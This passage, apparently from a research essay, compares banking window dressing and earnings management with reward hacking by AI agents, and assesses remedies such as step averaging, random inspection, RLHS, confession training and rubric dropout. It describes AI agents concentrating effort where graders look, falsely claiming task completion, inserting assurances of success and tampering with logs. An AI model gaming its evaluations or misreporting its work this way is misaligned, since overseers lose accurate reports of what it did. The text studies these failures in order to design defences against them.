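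Watching a single threshold can also mislead. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found that the gap at zero profit shrank over time, while the gap at analysts' forecasts grew. They think forecasts had become the more important target, so the shift wasn't necessarily an attempt to avoid detection. But anyone who looked only at the gap at zero profit would have concluded that companies were managing their earnings less.

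Keeping a test out of the reward slows this loss of value but may not prevent it. If developers train 20 versions of an agent and release the one with the fewest flagged runs, they are still selecting for whatever the test fails to detect. To find out whether the chosen version is better, they need another test that they didn't use to choose it.

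## Designing evaluations that reward the whole task

Testing for gaming after training is hard, so it helps to design a score that gives the agent little to gain from polishing one moment. The most direct method is to weight each moment properly, which banking regulators are now trying to do.

### Averaging over the whole period

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with averages for ten of the 13 indicators, since the other three already cover the whole year. The Committee preferred averaging daily figures but also asked for comments on using month-end or quarter-end figures.

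The bank in the earlier example cut its score from 140 to 121 by shrinking for the reporting date. If the score were a daily average over the year's 250 working days, staying small for five of them would lower it by only 0.4 points, because those days have 2 per cent of the weight. To get below 130, the bank would have to stay small for more than half the year, and it would then pose less risk for most of the year.

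Averaging over fewer dates leaves more room for window dressing. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, point out that the year-end figure still has one-fourth of the weight in an average of quarter-end figures and one-twelfth in an average of month-end figures. A bank could also shrink for five days around every date used in the average.

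| Figures used | Fall in score from one five-day cut at year-end | Days of cuts needed for the full 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 19 | 5 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 4.8 | 20 |
| Average of month-ends | 1.6 | 60 |
| Daily average | 0.4 | 250 |

Regulators have already used both methods for the leverage ratio. American banks calculate its balance-sheet part from daily averages, while many European banks have used the quarter-end figure. The quarter-end withdrawals that Munyan found in the American repo market came from non-US banks. American and European banks differ in other ways, but the American banks' behaviour also supports the explanation that banks cut back on the dates when they are measured. Their G-SIB scores still used year-end figures for derivatives, and the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) cites an analysis in which US G-SIBs cut their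 derivatives at year-end more than other banks did.

Averaging can also make banks do less business all year, because a bank that can no longer shrink just for the reporting date has to hold more capital or stay smaller. Kotidis and van Horen studied large British banks that moved to daily averages for the leverage ratio in 2017, and found that the dealers under the most pressure cut their repo business with small clients.

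The Basel Committee finalised its measures in October 2026. For the American version, the Federal Reserve had proposed in March that US G-SIBs report daily averages for items that are easy to trade, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for items that are hard to value. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rule shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Board scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

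The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging would raise US G-SIBs' scores by 2 to 3 per cent under the international method and about 2 per cent under its own stricter method. Other changes in the package outweigh this increase, so the whole package would lower their surcharges by about $23 billion.

Banks object to the cost of frequent averaging. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents large American banks, argued that it would bring "no marginal benefit", since researchers had found window dressing in only one of the 13 indicators and in three of six years. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* asks for monthly averages of derivatives. Banks periodically cancel offsetting contracts, and SIFMA says daily figures would include contracts that are about to be cancelled. This concern is reasonable, but a monthly figure would give banks a reason to schedule the cancellations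 just before the month ends.

Exempting some banks or items creates a similar problem. The Basel Committee warned that banks could move their window dressing to whichever indicators use less frequent averages. Torstensson and Welz add that if only G-SIBs must report averages, banks just below the threshold have even more reason to stay below it.

The Federal Reserve also wants to make the thresholds less important. Under its own method, the surcharge rises by half a percentage point every 100 points. It proposed raising the surcharge by a tenth of a percentage point every 20 points above the lowest band instead. Falling below a threshold would then save a bank a fifth as much capital, although more banks would be near one.

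An AI developer can average an agent's performance over a whole task by grading every step of the trajectory and weighting each grade by the step's share of the value. Healy and Lenz's cumulative growth figure similarly summarizes the whole period for voters. Banks can compute a daily total from their records, but someone has to judge the quality of an agent's work, and judging every step of a long task is expensive.

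### Unpredictable inspection

Checking a few steps at random takes less work than checking them all. If every step has the same chance of inspection, the agent can't gain by favouring a particular one. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when random checking is better than announcing what the inspector will check.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the inspector can check $m$ of them. Careless work saves the agent $c$ on each step and costs it a penalty $K$ if the inspector checks that step. With secret inspections, the agent works carefully when

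$$\frac{m}{n}K>c .$$

If an inspector secretly checks 5 of 100 steps at random, and the penalty for a careless step is 10, the expected penalty per careless step is 0.5. When carelessness saves the agent 1 per step, it will be careless on all 100. Announcing which five steps will be checked at least makes the agent careful on those five, just as a police force with few officers can stop speeding on some roads by saying where they are. If the penalty rises to 30, the expected penalty is 1.5, and secret inspections make the agent careful on all 100 steps.

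Lazear's agent can choose to do less work. In the earlier ten-step model, the agent's total effort is fixed, so under random inspection it does best to spread that effort evenly, however rare the checks are. Announced checks are therefore most useful when inspections are too weak to make the agent work carefully at all.

The best timing also depends on the inspector's purpose. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company whose quality depends on its past effort. When the inspector cares only about incentives, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment, so that a company that has just passed one can't relax. When the inspector also needs up-to-date information, scheduled reviews can be better because they don't waste an inspection soon after the last one. In intermediate cases, a combination can be best.

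Hospital staff know about an unannounced inspection once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied such inspections in American hospitals and found that 7.03 per cent of older patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff changed how they worked while inspectors were watching, even though they couldn't prepare for the date.

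AI developers can avoid this problem because they have a record of the whole run. They can draw the sample after the agent has finished, so there is no inspector for the agent to notice. If they give step $t$ a chance $p_t$ of inspection, they can estimate the value of the run by

$$\hat V=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{c_t\,q_t}{p_t},$$

where $c_t$ is again the step's share of the value and $q_t$ its quality. Dividing by $p_t$ makes the estimate correct on average, even if the developer checks some steps more often than others.

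Sampling would usually identify the better of the two translated manuals. Suppose a grader reads three random chapters of each. Run A's sample always averages 6. Run B has eight chapters that score 3 and two that score 9, so its sample averages more than 6 only if it includes both 9s, which happens one time in 15.

Judges of phone agents were about as accurate with eight evenly spaced screenshots as with eight chosen for their apparent importance. The experiment did not test what agents learn from such scores. Evenly spaced samples are predictable, so an agent might learn to prepare for them.

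Random samples often miss rare disasters. If one of the 100 commands in a run deletes the user's files, a random sample of five commands has a 5 per cent chance of including it. Developers should therefore check every irreversible action and sample the rest. The grader also needs enough context to tell whether a step was useful, so each check can take a lot of work.

### Rewards without a threshold

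A pass mark distorts effort even when the score is accurate, because extra work affects the result only near the mark. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987) shows conditions under which the best contract pays a fixed amount for every unit of the final total. In its model, the worker sees how the job is going and can adjust at every moment. Under this contract an extra unit of output always earns the same amount, so the worker has no reason to speed up or slow down.

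The proof needs strong assumptions. The worker's attitude to risk must not change with wealth, the cost of effort must be expressible in money, the job must stay the same over time, and the employer must be able to measure the total. Linear pay also doesn't correct a total that weights the steps wrongly, so if the last step has five times its proper weight, the agent still shifts effort to it.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software company whose commission rates rose with each salesperson's quarterly sales. Salespeople gave customers larger discounts to close deals in the quarters that paid them best, which cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. Giving AI agents partial credit instead of a pass or fail would reduce this kind of incentive. But the judge must then reliably distinguish a 62 from a 66, and random scoring errors too small to change a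 pass or fail result would affect training.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007) looked for a score that fund managers couldn't improve by changing their strategy partway through. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure, divides a fund's average return above a safe investment by the variability of its returns. A manager with no special knowledge can raise it by taking less risk after a lucky start and more after an unlucky one. Their alternative, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, is

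$$\Theta=\frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the fund's return in year $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the return on a safe investment, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for risk. With $\rho=3$ and a safe return of zero, a fund that gains 10 per cent in each of two years scores 9.5 per cent. A fund that gains 50 per cent and then loses 20 per cent has a higher average return, 15 per cent, but scores −0.2 per cent.

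This works because each year enters the sum separately, so earlier results don't change which strategy is best now. Each further gain within a year also counts for less, so one spectacular year can't make up for a terrible one. The measure needs accurate returns for every period and a value of $\rho$ that suits the benchmark investment. It is "manipulation-proof" only against trading strategies, so a manager can still raise the score by reporting false returns.

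A developer could apply the same idea by scoring each run as the sum of the square roots of its chapters' quality scores. Run A then scores 24.5 and run B 19.9, and an agent that has already written a brilliant chapter still gains from writing the next one well. But if the user cares about the plain total, the square root makes the agent too cautious. Someone also has to judge the quality of each chapter, whereas a fund has a market price each day.

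### Waiting for the consequences

Some damage becomes visible only later. None of the pump maker's methods of finding the missing million increased its total profit over two quarters, so a bonus based on both quarters would remove the reward for using them.

European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40 per cent of the variable pay of their most important risk-takers, generally for four or five years. The United States relies more on clawbacks, which recover money already paid. Under a 2022 SEC rule, listed companies that have to correct their accounts must recover excess bonuses from the previous three years, even if the executive did nothing wrong.

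Clawbacks can push managers towards real earnings management, such as cutting research. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies relied less on accruals and more on real methods after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. Other companies made the same shift after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The shift happens because a company may have to correct a false estimate but never has to correct its accounts for cutting research. Deferral also covers real decisions, provided the harm appears before the deferral ends and reduces the payment.

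Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed judgement on AI assistants in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Suppose a shopper wants a television with a particular feature, and the assistant doesn't know whether a model has it. A confident "yes" gets a good rating if the shopper rates the assistant right after the conversation. RLHS collects the rating only after simulating what happens next, such as the shopper buying the television and discovering that the feature is missing.

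The researchers compared RLHS with standard RLHF on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. RLHS produced assistants that served users' real interests better. In a study with human users, people using these assistants reached their goals more often and were more satisfied, even though the training had used only simulated feedback. The assistants also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

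These were short consultations whose outcomes were easy to imagine. The consequences of a large code change are much harder to simulate, and a simulator can have its own faults. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, learned to insert assurances of success. Waiting for real consequences avoids these problems but slows training. As a compromise, a developer could recheck a sample of finished programs later and use the corrected scores in the next round of training.

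### More frequent evaluation

Evidence from companies is mixed on whether adding reporting dates reduces the gaming that a single date may invite. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, followed American companies from 1950 to 1970 as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Investment fell substantially compared with companies whose reporting didn't change. Ernstberger, Link and colleagues (2017) found more real earnings management in Europe after the European Union required extra reports between the half-yearly ones.

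Britain introduced mandatory quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped it in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that the requirement had no clear effect on investment, and fewer than a tenth of the companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. The British reports could be brief and descriptive, which may explain why they put less pressure on managers than full American accounts. Investors' expectations may matter more than the legal minimum.

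In September 2025 President Trump called for American companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would propose a rule change. The British evidence suggests that many companies would keep reporting quarterly if they had the choice.

An evaluation can measure more often without judging more often. Under daily averaging, a regulator gets one score a year based on 250 days. Under quarterly reporting, investors judge a company four times a year, and an investment that takes two years to pay off looks like a cost in every report until then. Similarly, if a grader scores each of an agent's steps on visible progress as soon as it happens, training discourages the agent from spending its first three steps reading unfamiliar code. A grader who scores the same steps after the task has ended can see whether the reading helped.

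### Paying for evidence and admissions

Most of these remedies change how much each moment counts, but handling misreporting requires better evidence about what happened. Evaluators can have the judge award points only for claims it can match to the logs. They can also remove the closing message or have a second party check the result.

The evidence for requiring proof is encouraging but incomplete. Requiring quotations exposed the self-praising model in *OPD Before RL*, and FaithDetector caught most of the unfaithful claims in its test. Both tests applied the stricter check after the work was done, so they show that it can find misreporting but not how an agent trained against it would respond. Developers can prevent such an agent from tampering with the logs by recording tool calls outside its control, but shallow work that it reports accurately is harder to catch.

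Developers can also make honesty more profitable. Suppose finished work earns 1, an honest report of unfinished work earns $h$, and a false claim of completion earns 1 if nobody catches it and $-L$ if somebody does. If the chance of detection is $d$ and finishing the job costs the agent $k$, perhaps through a penalty for computing time, honesty beats lying and finishing beats stopping when

$$(1-d)-dL<h<1-k .$$

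With $d=0.3$ and $L=1$, the reward for honesty must exceed 0.4. If finishing the task reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5, any reward between 0.4 and 0.5 works. If it reduces the payoff by 0.7, no reward works, because one large enough to stop the lying also makes giving up better than finishing. Raising detection to $d=0.6$ reduces the lower limit to −0.2, which makes a workable reward possible again. Rewarding honesty therefore complements checking but cannot replace it.

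OpenAI researchers avoided part of this conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). After its normal answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The researchers rewarded this report only for honesty, and an admission didn't reduce the reward for the answer. Across their tests, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. The method gives a supervisor a much better idea of where to look, but it doesn't stop the model from cutting corners, and the judge of the confession can make mistakes.

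### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric scores are easier to exploit if the same criteria count every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. They scored all 16 answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The judge already marked every criterion in one call, so the change added almost no computation.

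They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to a different set of questions. The table shows Claude's average scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters) late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
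| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50 per cent dropout. Stopping early would have helped more, since the model without dropout had reached 67.5 around step 200. But a developer needs the stronger judge to find that point, and that judge cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

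Several criteria may reward the same thing in different words. If each of three near-copies independently has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Dropout is unlikely to correct uneven weighting. Yang and colleagues show that it changes the scale of the expected update but not its direction, and mainly adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion. If nine-tenths of a rubric's points reward including facts, then on average about nine-tenths of the points in a random half of the rubric will too. The experiments also used single written answers, so they didn't test whether dropout affects how an agent divides its effort over a long task.

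### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Remedy | Effort shifting | Misreporting | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading and averaging every step | Strong, if the weights are right | Weak if the grader trusts the agent's account | None from training; carried over from banking |
| Grading a random sample of steps | Strong, if checks are frequent or penalties large | Useful if graders inspect the work itself | Sampling tested for judges' accuracy only |
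| Linear reward | Removes the distortion around a pass mark | Reduces the gain from a small lie near the mark | None; carried over from the theory of pay |
| Manipulation-proof measure | Discourages gambling and coasting | None | None; carried over from fund management |
| Deferred judgement | Useful if the harm appears in time | Useful if the truth comes out | RLHS, in short consultations |
| Clawbacks | Can make it worse | Useful if someone finds the error | None; carried over from company pay |
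| More frequent judgement | Can make it worse | Uncertain | None; carried over from company reporting |
| Credit only for evidence in the logs | Weak | Strong, if the logs are secure | Tested for checking reports, not for training agents |
| Reward for honest admissions | Weak | Strong, if detection is good enough | Confessions, in one model |
| Rubric dropout | Unknown | Some benefit against exploiting a weak judge | Single written answers |

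Only RLHS, confessions and rubric dropout have been used in training in these experiments, and none of the three tests measured effort shifting. Random sampling combined with secure logs looks like the best method to test in the missing experiment on long tasks. Random sampling gives the agent a reason to work evenly, the logs let the grader check what it did, and developers already have most of the records they would need.
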